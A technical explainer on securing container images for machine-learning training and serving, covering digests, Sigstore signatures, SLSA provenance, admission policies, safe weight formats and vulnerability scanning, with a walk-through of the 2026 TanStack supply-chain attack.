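# Validated container images and secure environments for machine-learning training and deployment

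## Containers, images and the machine-learning software stack

A container is a process, or a group of processes, that an operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. It still shares the machine's kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and hardware. Each container starts from a container image, a package of files and settings that contains a program and the libraries it needs. Engineers train and serve most machine-learning models in containers, largely because the software beneath a model is bulky, dependent on specific versions and hard to install identically on two machines. The container security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2017) describes containers as "a form of operating system virtualization combined with application software packaging". The security of a container therefore depends on what is in the package and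 on how well the isolation holds.

### How a container differs from a virtual machine

From the inside, a container looks much like a virtual machine. A virtual machine boots a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware presented by a program called a hypervisor. With containers, as Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone (2017) explain in *Application Container Security Guide*, many applications run on the same kernel, and components of the operating system keep them apart. This makes containers quick to start and lets one host run many of them. It also means that an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw from inside one container may get past the isolation of every container on that host, whereas an attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. The two are often combined, since cloud providers commonly rent out virtual machines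 on which customers run containers.

A Linux container is a combination of several kernel mechanisms, assembled by the container runtime, the program that starts containers. The two main ones are namespaces and control groups (cgroups). According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside it appear to have their own copy. For example, two containers can each have a process number 1, and processes in one container cannot see those in the other. Network interfaces, host names, user accounts and the list of mounted file systems have namespaces too. A cgroup caps how much processor time, memory, network bandwidth and disk traffic a set of processes can use, so that one runaway job cannot deprive the others of resources.

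Neither mechanism provides complete isolation by itself. Chandramouli (2017), in *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments*, notes that a new mount namespace begins with its parent's view of the file system, so it does not separate one container's data from another's until the runtime also gives the container a different root directory. Chandramouli also notes that some resources, such as devices, have no namespace at all. This gap matters more for machine learning than for an ordinary web server, because a GPU is a device. Linux has no namespace that would give each container its own isolated view of the GPU, so the operator has to give the container access to the real one, usually through a cgroup rule that lists the permitted devices.

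### Images, layers, tags, digests and registries

An image is a stack of layers, each recording files added, changed or deleted in a file system. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* gives the example of a small Python program. The first layer holds basic commands and a package manager, the second a Python runtime, the third the program's list of required packages, the fourth those packages, and the fifth the source code. Another Python program can reuse the lower layers and add only its own. When a container starts, the runtime stacks the layers into a single directory tree and puts a new writable directory on top. The container's changes go there, so the image stays unchanged.

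Layers do not change once they are created. If one layer adds a file containing a password and a later layer deletes that file, the running container no longer shows it, but anyone who downloads the image can still read the password in the earlier layer.

The common image format comes from the Open Container Initiative's *oci image spec*, an industry standard. It describes a manifest, a short text file that lists the image's configuration and its layers. The manifest refers to each of them by digest, which is a cryptographic hash of the content. For content C, the digest is

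D = "sha256:" + hex(SHA-256(C)),

where the second part always runs to 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest of an image is the hash of its manifest. Changing one byte in one layer changes that layer's digest, hence the text of the manifest, hence the digest of the whole image. Anyone who downloads the image can recompute the hashes and compare. The check works even if the server is untrustworthy, provided that the digest itself arrived by a route the attacker could not alter. A match shows that the content is the content somebody hashed. It carries no information about whether that content is safe.

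An image name can also point to an index, a list of manifests for different processor types, so the same name gives an Intel machine and an ARM machine different files. The index has its own digest, so a team that tests only the Intel version and then approves the index's digest also approves files it never tested.

Images are kept in a registry, a server that stores and distributes them. ORAS's *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard*, from a project that makes registry tools, divides an image's address into the registry, the repository (the collection of versions of one image) and a tag or digest. A tag is a human-readable label, such as "v1.0" or "latest", that resolves to a digest. Users can omit much of the address. For example, Docker expands "nginx", the name of a web server, to docker.io/library/nginx:latest. Users may not notice that they have accepted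 a default registry and tag.

The owner of a tag can move it to different contents at any time. *Images*, a page in the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator (software that decides which machine runs which container), warns that a moved tag can leave a cluster running a mix of old and new code. By default, a machine that already holds an image under a tag other than "latest" does not fetch it again, so a machine that joins the cluster after the tag has moved gets different contents from the machines that already had the image. Naming the image by digest avoids this problem. If an address contains both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes uses only the digest to fetch the image.

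### One model from training to serving

Suppose a team wants to fine-tune a language model to sort customers' letters. A developer first writes a Dockerfile, a text recipe that names a base image and the commands to run on it. *Studying the Practices of Deploying Machine Learning Projects on Docker* (Openja, Majidi and colleagues, 2022) examined 406 open-source projects and found that most base images supplied an operating system such as Ubuntu, a GPU runtime, a language such as Python, or a machine-learning framework. A build program follows the recipe and uploads the resulting image to a registry. The orchestrator then finds a machine with a free GPU, and that machine downloads the image and starts the training container. Using credentials it receives at startup, the container loads the training data and the original model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from a storage system.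 Hours or days later, the training script writes new weights back to storage and the container stops.

Serving a model usually needs a second image, with server code instead of a training script. The server code loads the finished weights and answers requests over the network. A container started from this image may run for months, and strangers can send it input.

*ML in a Box* (Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,993 machine-learning Dockerfiles by purpose and found that 31.7% were for inference (serving a trained model) and 15.4% for training. Another 29.2% were sandboxes, which run no fixed program and instead let a developer open a session and type commands. Sandboxes are probably the hardest of the three to confine, since nobody can list in advance what they will need. The study also found that the base image makes up only 16 to 21% of the finished image's size. Choosing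 a trustworthy base is therefore sensible but leaves out the project's own layers, which make up most of the image.

The table shows where each part normally lives and whether the image's digest covers it.

| Part | Where it normally lives | Covered by the image digest? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system packages (shell, C library, utilities) | Training and serving images | Yes |
| Python and its packages | Training and serving images | Yes |
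| CUDA libraries (NVIDIA's code for computing on GPUs) | Training and serving images that use a GPU | Yes |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Training image; often the serving image too | Yes |
| Training script | Training image | Yes, if copied in |
| Server code | Serving image | Yes |
| Weights and training data | Storage, mounted or downloaded at startup | Only if copied in |
| Credentials | Supplied at startup | No |
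| Kernel and GPU driver | Host | No |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Host | No |

The CUDA libraries are part of the container image, while the GPU driver belongs to the host. This boundary causes confusion, and Jebari and colleagues list CUDA and cuDNN, a library of neural-network operations, under "accelerator drivers". Part of the driver runs inside the kernel and controls the card. The rest is a set of libraries that must exactly match the kernel part, so an image cannot sensibly include its own copy. Instead, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes the host's GPU devices and driver libraries available inside the container when it starts. A GPU container therefore always runs some code that was never in its image, and no check of the image can cover that code. The Toolkit also runs with high privileges on the host, which makes flaws in it more serious than flaws in most of the libraries above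 it.

Teams can store model weights and datasets inside the image or outside it. In 29 projects with efficient builds, Jebari and colleagues found seven commits (recorded changes to the code) that moved datasets out of the image and five that moved model weights out, to make images smaller and rebuilds less frequent. This is worthwhile for speed, but the image's digest then no longer determines which weights the server loads. The weights therefore need their own hash or signature, especially because some weight formats can run code when a program opens them. For credentials, Kubernetes guidance is to keep sensitive data out of the image altogether and store it in a separate object called a Secret.

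### What "validated" means

Here, a validated image is one whose exact digest has passed a stated set of checks on origin, contents and configuration. The definition specifies a digest because a tag can later point to a different image from the one that passed. Unless the checks are stated, "validated" could mean anything from a full review to a clean result from one scanner.

No single standard defines a "validated container image". The Open Container Initiative standardizes the image format, and NIST's guide gives advice. The 2024 guidance of the US National Security Agency and its partners recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, but it does not create a certification for images. Vendors therefore write their own lists of checks. *Security Development Lifecycle for NVIDIA AI Enterprise* describes scans for known vulnerabilities and for passwords or keys left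 in the code, accounts without administrator rights, removal of unused packages, a review of the software bill of materials (SBOM, a machine-readable list of components) and a signature on every image in NVIDIA's public catalog. An automated gate blocks the release of software that fails a readiness check, though NVIDIA says it is still rolling out the gate across the product line. Only a selected set of images meets the baseline for FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's approval program for cloud services, so even with one vendor a buyer has to ask which checks a given image passed.

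"Validated" also has a narrower official sense. Under FIPS 140, a US federal standard for cryptography, an accredited laboratory tests a cryptographic module, and a government program then issues a certificate for particular versions of it. The certificate covers only the module, so an image with a FIPS-validated encryption library may also contain a web server with a serious vulnerability.

Validation also goes out of date, because researchers keep finding flaws in code whose digest has not changed. A validation result therefore needs a date as well as a digest. Jebari and colleagues counted 1,057,406 commits across 939 training and inference Dockerfiles and found that 44.4% of them changed the Dockerfile or a file that goes into the image. Teams surely do not build and deploy after every commit, but each build that follows such a change has a new digest and has not been checked. Only automated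 checks can keep up at that pace. Checking the Dockerfile is a poor substitute for checking the image, because a Dockerfile that asks for the newest version of a package can produce a different image next month or fail to build. When the same researchers tried to build 1,803 Dockerfiles, only 41% of the builds succeeded.

### Attack surface and four routes of attack

NIST's glossary defines *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A container's attack surface is the code, interfaces and credentials that an attacker can reach and try to exploit. For a serving container, these include its network port, the libraries that parse requests, the code that loads weights, the kernel functions it may call, the GPU driver and any storage credentials it holds. The container's size in gigabytes is only a rough guide to its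 attack surface, because a large library that no request can reach may matter less than a few hundred lines of code that process every request.

An attacker can target these components in four ways. Souppaya and colleagues base their guide's example scenarios on the first three: a poisoned image, a vulnerability in an image and an exploit of the container runtime.

A malicious component is code that an attacker has placed in the image or among the files it loads. It might be a Python package whose name is one letter away from that of a popular package, a base image that has been tampered with, or a weights file that runs hidden code when loaded. The victims install it themselves, and it runs with whatever access the container has.

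A known flaw in a legitimate component is an unintentional mistake that somebody has found and published, but that remains in the image because the image still holds the old version. Each published flaw gets a CVE identifier, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a number, in a public catalogue. Many also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where 9.0 and above counts as critical. The base score measures how severe the flaw is in general, not whether a particular container ever runs the faulty code or how likely an attack is.

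In a container escape, or breakout to the host, an attacker already running code inside a container uses a flaw in the kernel, the runtime or the GPU software, or a careless setting, to reach the host. Chandramouli assumes that the attacker first exploits the application or its faulty configuration, then attacks the runtime and the kernel. A malicious component or a known flaw can therefore give the attacker initial access. On a shared GPU machine, an escape may expose other customers' models.

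Whoever controls the host can also attack a container from outside. A dishonest administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, can usually read the container's memory, copy the model's weights from it and change the program as it runs. Chandramouli counts the runtime and the host's kernel among the possible sources of attack, and describes hardware protection for that case, starting with the enclaves (encrypted regions of memory) that Intel introduced in 2015. Validating the image is little help here, because the attacker controls the host that checks the digest.

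## What signatures, build records and admission policies prove

If the host is honest, a cluster can verify, among other things, that an image's bytes are the expected ones, who signed it and which source code it came from before starting it. These checks rest on cryptography, so their guarantees hold for every image unless someone breaks the hash function or takes over a trusted identity. Each guarantee is narrow, though, and in May 2026 attackers published malicious software whose signatures and build records passed every formal check.

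### The hashes behind an image digest

The manifest, whose hash is the image's digest, is short enough to read. The example in the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Manifest Specification* lists a configuration file of 7,023 bytes and three compressed layers of 32,654, 16,724 and 73,109 bytes, each with its own digest. Write h for SHA-256, K for the configuration and L₁ to Lₙ for the layers. The manifest M is then a text that contains

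h(K), h(L₁), …, h(Lₙ),

and the digest of the image is h(M).

To change a layer without changing h(M), an attacker has to find a different layer or a different manifest with the same hash as the original. Nobody has done either for SHA-256. It is easier to prepare two files in advance, one harmless and one malicious, that share a hash. This is practical for MD5, an older hash function, but for SHA-256 it would take about 2¹²⁸ hash computations by known methods. The manifest also gives the size of each part. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Content Descriptors* recommends comparing sizes before computing any hash, which leaves an attacker fewer candidate files to try.

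The configuration file holds the image's default settings, such as the command to run, the environment variables and the user account, so the digest covers those too. But Kubernetes lets whoever deploys the container override most of them, and a container from a validated image can still run with administrator rights if its deployment settings grant them.

Under version 1.0.1 and earlier of the image specification, one digest did not always mean one image, because a program could read the same document as either a manifest or an index, according to Ecosyste.ms' security advisory *Clarify mediaType handling*. A scanner and a runtime could in principle have drawn different contents from the same digest. Version 1.0.2 fixed this by recommending that each document state its own type.

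A signature cannot go inside the image it signs, because adding it would change the image's digest. *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (Open Container Initiative, 2024) describes the "subject" field that version 1.1 of the specification added for this reason. The registry stores the signature as a small separate item whose subject field contains the image's digest, and a client can request every item that refers to that digest. Because the image does not refer back to its signature, an intruder in the registry can withhold the signature without changing the image, so a cluster has to treat a missing signature as a failed check.

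### How Sigstore ties a signature to an identity

Publishers use signatures to get a trustworthy digest to their users. In the traditional method, the publisher guards a long-lived private key and gives out the matching public key. NVIDIA signs its catalog images this way, and customers can check them with its public key and ordinary open-source tools. But long-lived keys are hard to manage. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, points out that the publisher has to distribute the public key without letting an attacker swap it and, if the private key leaks, convince users that the replacement is genuine.

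Sigstore's default method avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to a login. It works in this order:

1. The signing tool, Cosign, creates a pair of keys in memory, one private and one public.
2. Cosign obtains an identity token, a short statement signed by a login provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The token names the person who is signing or, in an automated build, the job.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to that identity. The certificate expires within minutes.
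4. Cosign signs the image's digest with the private key and sends the digest, the signature and the public key to Rekor, a public log that adds a timestamp and never deletes entries.
5. Cosign destroys the private key.

Someone who later wants to check the image has a digest D, a signature s, a certificate containing the public key p, and a log entry made at time t. The check succeeds if

Verify(p, D, s) is true, t lies between the certificate's start and expiry, and the identity in the certificate is on the checker's list.

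The certificate has usually expired long before anyone runs this check, but the check still works because the log entry shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

The last condition is the easiest to leave out. The rule has to specify whose signature it accepts, because anyone with a Google account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature for any image. A rule that accepts any valid signature therefore keeps out almost nobody.

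The public log lets owners notice misuse of their identity. If a thief signs an image with a stolen login, the signature appears in the log, so Sigstore advises owners to watch it for their own identity. If nobody watches, the log still helps investigators afterwards, but it will not stop the thief's image from passing verification. Users must still trust the login provider, Fulcio and Rekor, and they receive the keys for the last two through The Update Framework, a separate system for secure updates.

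### Provenance and the SLSA build levels

A signature shows who vouched for an image but not how it was built, so a signed image could still have been built on a laptop from modified code. Provenance is a signed record of the source and build system that produced an image. The main specification for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which an industry group maintains. The current version, 1.2, dates from November 2025.

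A provenance record contains the finished image's digest, the builder's identity, the build type, the external parameters (such as the source repository and branch), and a list of dependencies. How much to trust the record depends on how easily an attacker could have influenced it, which SLSA grades by build level.

| Level | What the builder must provide | What the level protects against |
|---|---|---|
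| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A provenance record, possibly unsigned and incomplete | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong code |
| Build L2 | A record that a hosted build platform generates and signs | Changes to the image or the record after the build |
| Build L3 | All of L2, plus isolation between builds and signing keys that build steps cannot reach | Tampering during the build |

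The largest practical step in SLSA's build levels is from L2 to L3. At L2 the build platform signs the record, but the project's own scripts run where the image is built and may be able to influence later builds or read the signing credentials. According to SLSA, forging the record at this level requires a deliberate attack that "may be easy to perform". At L3 the attacker needs to exploit a flaw in the platform itself.

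SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* notes that L3 still does not cover a malicious insider at the company that runs the builds, so each user has to decide which build platforms to trust and up to what level. An image's level also does not extend to its components, so a serving image can have L3 provenance while every Python package in it has none. This is deliberate, because requiring equal levels throughout would force everyone to protect the oldest and least risky components before anything else.

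Version 1.2 also added the Source Track (SLSA, 2025), a separate set of levels that cover who wrote a change to the source code, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether somebody could have rewritten the code's history.

### Component lists and independent rebuilds

Provenance is a poor guide to what is in an image because its list of dependencies is best-effort and an entry need not include a version number. An SBOM lists the components in detail, and an SBOM attestation is a signed statement that ties such a list to one digest. Without the signature, an SBOM is an ordinary text file that anyone can edit or pair with the wrong image. NVIDIA lets customers download SBOMs for its enterprise containers as JSON files.

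A component list, or SBOM, is most valuable when somebody discovers a flaw deep in a program's dependencies. In 2021 a severe flaw came to light in Log4j, a Java logging library. The library was as many as twelve layers of dependencies down in some programs, according to *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). An operator with SBOMs can search them for the library's name, and scanners do much the same automatically. The signature shows who made the list and for which image, but the list's completeness depends on the tool that made it.

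A build is reproducible if the same inputs always give the same output, bit for bit. Anyone can then check a container image's builder by building the image again from the same source and comparing the digests. The two digests match if neither builder tampered with the build. An attacker who has corrupted one build platform would have to corrupt the other in the same way to avoid a mismatch.

Rebuilding an image independently and comparing digests is probably the best defense against a dishonest builder, but few machine-learning teams can do it yet. A different timestamp in one file or a newer version of one package changes the digest. Most of the Dockerfiles that Jebari and colleagues tried would not build, and matching every bit is a far harder test. SLSA lists other limits: two rebuilders who run the same pipeline software may share the same flaw, and a faithful rebuild reproduces any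 malicious code in the source or dependencies.

### Enforcement at admission

This evidence has no effect until something checks it. In Kubernetes, the natural place to check it is admission. Every request to start a container goes to the API server, the program that receives all instructions to the cluster. After the API server verifies who sent the request and whether they have permission, it passes the request to admission controllers, which can change or reject it before the cluster acts on it. An admission policy for images usually runs as a separate program that the API server calls at this point.

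Google has enforced a similar rule on its internal clusters for years with a system called Binary Authorization for Borg. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider it one of the foundations of their approach to AI software.

A registry can verify an image's provenance when someone uploads it, which protects all of the registry's users. But according to SLSA's verification guidance, this check gives no protection if an attacker takes over the registry. A check at admission still protects the cluster in that case, because the cluster compares the evidence with its own list of trusted builders and identities.

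The policy also needs expected values to check provenance against. A team can easily set these for its own images because it knows its source repository and build workflow. For other people's software, the same guidance suggests either getting the expected values from the producer over an authenticated channel or accepting the first version as it is and raising an alert if a later version's provenance differs. The second method gives no protection if the first version was already malicious.

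Checking every record for every component each time a container starts would be slow. SLSA defines a verification summary, a short signed statement in which a trusted checker records that an image passed a given policy. The cluster then needs to check only the summary, including that it identifies the image the cluster requested. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute a different image along with that image's own genuine summary.

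Admission policies have weaknesses of their own. An operator can set a cluster to let requests through when the policy program fails to respond, which leaves the policy unenforced during an outage. Admission also happens only once, so a container that started last month keeps running even if the rules change or someone finds a flaw in the container. And anyone who can edit the policy can add a hostile repository to the approved list. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* recommends that two people approve every such change.

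### One serving image, from tag to decision

The team that fine-tuned a language model to sort customers' letters has built a serving image with Python, PyTorch and its own server code on top of an NVIDIA base image. Someone now asks the cluster to start `registry.example/letters/serve:v3`.

The policy program looks up the tag "v3" in the registry and receives a digest, such as sha256:9f2c…. It rewrites the request to use that digest, so moving the tag later does not affect this request.

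The program queries the registry for all artifacts whose subject is 9f2c… and finds a Sigstore signature. It verifies the signature against the digest, confirms that the log entry was made during the few minutes the certificate was valid, and checks the signer's identity against a list of accepted identities. The only identity on the list is the release workflow in the team's own repository, so even a trusted colleague's personal signature would fail this last check.

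**Provenance.** The program checks the signature on the provenance record and confirms that the record is about 9f2c…. It looks up the builder in its table of trusted platforms, which assigns this one L3, and ignores any level the builder claims for itself. The program then compares the source repository, build type and external parameters with the values it expects. It refuses the image if it finds a parameter it does not recognize, such as an extra compiler option, because an attacker could use it to change what the code does.

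The policy requires a signed component list (SBOM) and a signed scan result that is less than a week old and shows no known critical flaws. The scan has a time limit because it is the only part of the evidence that goes out of date.

All the checks pass, and the API server accepts the request. The chosen machine downloads the image by digest and recomputes the hashes. If a single byte is different, it will not start the container.

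The team now knows that a trusted build platform produced these exact bytes from the team's own repository. It knows less about the NVIDIA base image, because the provenance covers only the team's own build. Someone has to verify NVIDIA's signature when the build fetches the base image, and a cautious team makes this check part of the build.

### Weights loaded at startup

After the container starts, the server code downloads a file of model weights from storage that no check has covered. SLSA's threat model treats anything a program loads while running as a separate artifact with its own risks, so even L3 provenance for the image does not apply to the weights.

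For some file formats, this is as serious as leaving a program unchecked. Pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them, which can include a call to almost any function. Opening a pickle file can therefore run code that its author chose, with all the access that the serving container has. Chaudhuri and colleagues advise against pickle and point out that PyTorch's .pth files can also contain pickle data, and that TensorFlow's SavedModel format can hold layers that run arbitrary code. They report that researchers found several malicious models in 2023 and early 2024 that could steal data or install back doors on the machines of people who downloaded them.

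The simplest remedy is a file format that cannot hold instructions. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is plain numbers, which a program only needs to copy into memory. Safetensors is now a common format for openly published language models, and Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend it as a replacement for pickle. For older files, PyTorch's standard loading function has blocked most pickle instructions by default since version 2.6 (January 2025), though users can turn the restriction off.

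A safe file format protects only against harm when the file is opened. The weights may still come from a model that someone trained to misbehave on certain inputs, and nobody can detect that by reading them. Some published models also include Python files that the server has to run, and safetensors doesn't make those files safe.

A team that controls its own weights can easily tie them to the image by writing the SHA-256 hash of the weights file into the server's code or configuration, so that the server refuses any other file. The image digest then covers the hash, which in turn covers the weights, but each new version of the weights needs a new image. Alternatively, the team can store the weights in the registry as an item with its own manifest, digest and signature, which the image specification allows.

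Model signing is the more general answer. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, already let developers sign uploads with long-lived keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few did, probably because managing the keys took a lot of work. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has since developed a standard with NVIDIA and others, and released version 1.0 of the accompanying tool in April 2025. A large model may consist of dozens of files, so the tool hashes each one and signs the list of hashes. The signature can use a Sigstore identity or an ordinary key, and it can cover code, documents and datasets as well as the weights.

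Signatures cover a much smaller share of models than of containers. NVIDIA has only started to sign the models in its catalog and aims to sign all of them eventually. In 2026, users therefore still have to check whether each model is signed.

Provenance for models is less developed than signing, so a signed model usually shows who published the weights but little about how they were produced. Training is in principle a build that turns datasets and a framework into a set of weights, but Chaudhuri and colleagues describe how engineers often train in a series of improvised steps across several systems, sometimes feeding new data or code into a job that is already running. Datasets also change without getting a new version number. Rebuilding a model to compare hashes is rarely practical, because a training run can be very expensive and seldom gives identical results twice.

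### Which check catches which attack

The table assumes an attacker wants malicious code to run on the letter-sorting team's cluster. "Pinned digest" means the deployment names the image by digest from the start.

| Attack | Pinned digest | Signature from expected identity | Build L3 provenance | Independent rebuild | SBOM with recent scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag moved to other contents | Yes | Unless the team once signed them | Unless the team once built them | Unless they match a real release | Only if they have known flaws |
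| Stolen registry password | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compromised build server | No | No | If the attacker controls only a build | Yes, if the build is reproducible | No |
| Malicious dependency in the source | No | No | No | No | Only after someone reports it |
| Malicious code from trusted maintainers | No | No | No | No | No |

An attacker who cannot produce a new image with the team's signature can still do harm by moving a tag. For example, they can point "v3" at last year's release, which the team signed but which has since been found to have a serious flaw. Its signature and provenance are both genuine. Pinning the digest prevents this, and a time limit on scan results may catch it.

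An attacker with a stolen registry password can upload anything under the team's name but cannot make the release workflow sign it. The attacker can still stop the team from deploying by deleting images or their signatures, but that does much less harm than running the attacker's code. SLSA's catalogue of threats calls the direct upload of a malicious package the easiest attack to carry out, so a signature check blocks what attackers are most likely to try first.

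A compromised build server can get past the checks, depending on how much of it the attacker controls. L3 isolation protects the team's release from an attacker who controls only another build on the same platform, but an attacker who controls the platform itself can sign any record they like. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted a program in the software company's build system that added malicious code during each build, and customers installed the result as an ordinary update. An independent rebuild would have produced a different file.

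An image can contain a malicious dependency even when all its build records are accurate, because the team's own source lists the package and the builder fetches it. Requiring provenance for the package as well would expose one kind of attack, in which the published package does not match its public source code. This happened with event-stream, a JavaScript package whose attacker published a malicious version without changing the visible source. If the malicious code is in the dependency's source, provenance identifies that source, but someone still has to read it to find the malicious code.

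The clearest recent test of these limits came on May 11, 2026, with an attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reported that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. These JavaScript packages used the same Sigstore signatures and SLSA records that container images use, so the same limits apply to images.

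SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a review of the attack, traces it to three weaknesses in the project's automated builds. One workflow ran outsiders' proposed code with the project's own privileges. Different workflows shared a cache, so files that this code had altered ended up in the release build. And the release build held its login token in memory where other code in the same build could read it. The malicious packages therefore carried valid records with the correct builder, repository and workflow, and a policy that required all three would have accepted them.

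The platform met only L2, according to SLSA's review, although several news reports described the packages as having L3 provenance, which would have seriously undermined the whole scheme. L3 requires separate caches and signing credentials out of the build's reach. An L3 platform would have blocked this route, though not the first weakness, which lies outside SLSA's scope. Both release runs failed because a test found a problem, but the packages were already public by then. An alert for any package published by a failed run would have been a much simpler measure, and it could have limited the damage by warning the maintainers within minutes.

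Better build platforms do not help with the table's last row. A trusted maintainer could disguise harmful code as an ordinary improvement and get a colleague to approve it, through deception or collusion. An L3 platform would then build exactly what the repository contains, an independent rebuild would give the same digest, the SBOM would be correct and the scanner would find no known flaw. Two-person review under the Source Track makes this harder for someone acting alone, but SLSA states that it does not address reviewers who collude, miss a disguised flaw or approve without reading. SLSA describes the decision whether to trust a producer at all as "a judgement call with no straightforward answer."

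### Origin and safety

A signed image may still be malicious, so it is fair to question the value of signatures, build records and admission policies. *A Container Image Can Be Vulnerability-Free and Still Not Be Trustworthy* (De, 2026) gives an example. A contributor to Nx Console, a code editor extension, installed a malicious TanStack package during routine work. The package stole the contributor's GitHub token, and an attacker later used it to publish a malicious version of the extension through the normal channels. The publishing system accepted the release because the token belonged to a legitimate contributor.

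The objection is correct about what a signature proves, but signatures are mainly useful for supporting other checks, not replacing them. Even a careful review of the source code is little evidence about the running container unless something connects the two. Provenance links the container to its source, and a signed scan result links it to the scan. Without these links, an attacker can let the team examine one image and then run another.

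Signatures and provenance also reduce the number of people who can do harm. If an admission policy checks them, a stolen registry password is no longer enough to put code on the cluster, and an attacker has to compromise the source repository, the build platform, a dependency or the policy itself. Those attacks do happen, as happened with TanStack, but they generally take more work and leave more traces than uploading an image.

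The records are also useful after an attack. Once a team learns that a build platform or a package was compromised on a certain day, it can search its provenance and SBOMs for the affected images and replace only those. Chaudhuri and colleagues make the same case for models. If someone attacks a training platform, good records show which models the company needs to examine and perhaps retrain. Large training runs are expensive, so the company will want to keep that list short.

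## How image scanning works and what surveys of public images found

The letter-sorting team's cluster refuses any serving image unless a recent scan found no known critical flaws in it. An image scan compares the software in an image with public lists of known flaws, usually without running any of it. Scanning takes few resources, and surveys have repeatedly found known flaws in most public images. But two scanners often list very different flaws for the same image, and many of those flaws are in code that the container never runs.

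### From package list to pass or block

A scanner first lists the names and versions of the software in an image. It unpacks the layers and reads the records that package managers leave, such as Debian's database of installed packages and the metadata folder that Python's installer writes for each library. The resulting list is in effect an SBOM, and many scanners can also start from an existing SBOM. Software that somebody copied in without a package manager leaves no such record, so most scanners miss it. A few tools instead search compiled files for strings of text that identify the software, but *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026), which compares several scanners, describes this method as prone to false alarms and misses.

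The scanner then looks up each package in one or more vulnerability databases. An entry usually gives a range of versions, so an installed version v has the flaw if

first affected version ≤ v < first fixed version.

Suppose the team's server code uses version 0.11.0 of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. GCVE's database entry *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a user crash vLLM by sending it a specially made picture. The flaw affects versions from 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.12.0, so the scanner reports it.

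*Vulnerability Analysis of 2500 Docker Hub Images* (Wist, Helsem and Gligoroski, 2020) gives the usual severity bands for CVSS scores as low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. Databases can rate the same flaw differently, so a scanner needs a rule for choosing between them. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Response* sets out one such rule. NVIDIA uses GitHub's advisory database for Python libraries and other packages outside the operating system, ratings from the image's Linux distribution for operating-system packages, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for everything else.

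The scanner can then apply VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statements. A VEX statement names a product, a flaw and a status, such as "affected", "fixed" or "not affected". The vLLM flaw affects only servers that run models with the Idefics3 vision component. The letter-sorting model reads only text, so the team can issue a "not affected" statement and the scanner will drop the finding.

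NVIDIA issues VEX statements in three cases: the finding is wrong, something else in the image prevents exploitation, or NVIDIA or its partner Canonical has already patched the package but scanners still flag it. The last case arises because suppliers often add a fix to an old version instead of moving to a new one. For example, the release notes in NVIDIA's *pytorch pb25h1* list a patched copy of the web library tornado as "6.4.2+soss.1", and a scanner that reads only "6.4.2" will report a flaw that has already been fixed.

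VEX is a format for passing on a judgement. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) stress in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* that it does not check whether the judgement is right. A careless or dishonest supplier could use it to hide a real flaw. An admission policy should therefore accept VEX statements only if they are signed by someone on its list of trusted signers, as it does for images.

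Finally, a rule turns the remaining findings into a pass or a block. NVIDIA allows no critical or high-severity flaws when it publishes an image, with a documented exception process for flaws that have no fix yet. Such exceptions are hard to avoid. In late 2026, Debian listed at least four new PyTorch flaws as unfixed in all of its current releases, including the development version, so a team that blocked every known flaw could not have deployed an image containing Debian's PyTorch package.

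### Checks for secrets, settings and malware

Many scanning products also run other checks, such as secret scanning, which searches the layers for text that looks like a password, private key or access token. Secret scanners match patterns, so they can flag dummy keys in a library's test files as real ones. Some tools can test whether a suspected credential still works.

A configuration checker reads the image's default settings and file permissions. It can warn that the container will run as root, the account with full administrator rights, or that an environment variable contains a password. The checker does not need a vulnerability database to find these faults, and a fully patched image can still have them.

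Malware needs a further check because the CVE catalogue is meant for vulnerabilities, not malicious code. Antivirus programs mostly look for signatures of known malware. In *Malware Detection in Docker Containers*, Nousias, Katsaros and colleagues (2025) instead ran malware inside containers, deleted it, and trained a neural network to recognize the changes it had made to the file system. The network detected more compromised containers than the antivirus engines on VirusTotal did. However, its test set came from the same malware families as its training data, so it may do worse on new kinds of malware.

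### The ChimangoScan survey of Docker Hub

*Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) presents ChimangoScan, the broadest measurement of public images with several scanners. Its crawler indexed 12.7 million repositories on Docker Hub, the largest public registry. Docker Hub's search returns at most 10,000 results, so the crawler searched for names starting with each character and added another character whenever it hit the limit. A second program examined the layers of the 5.6 million most-downloaded repositories to find which images build on others.

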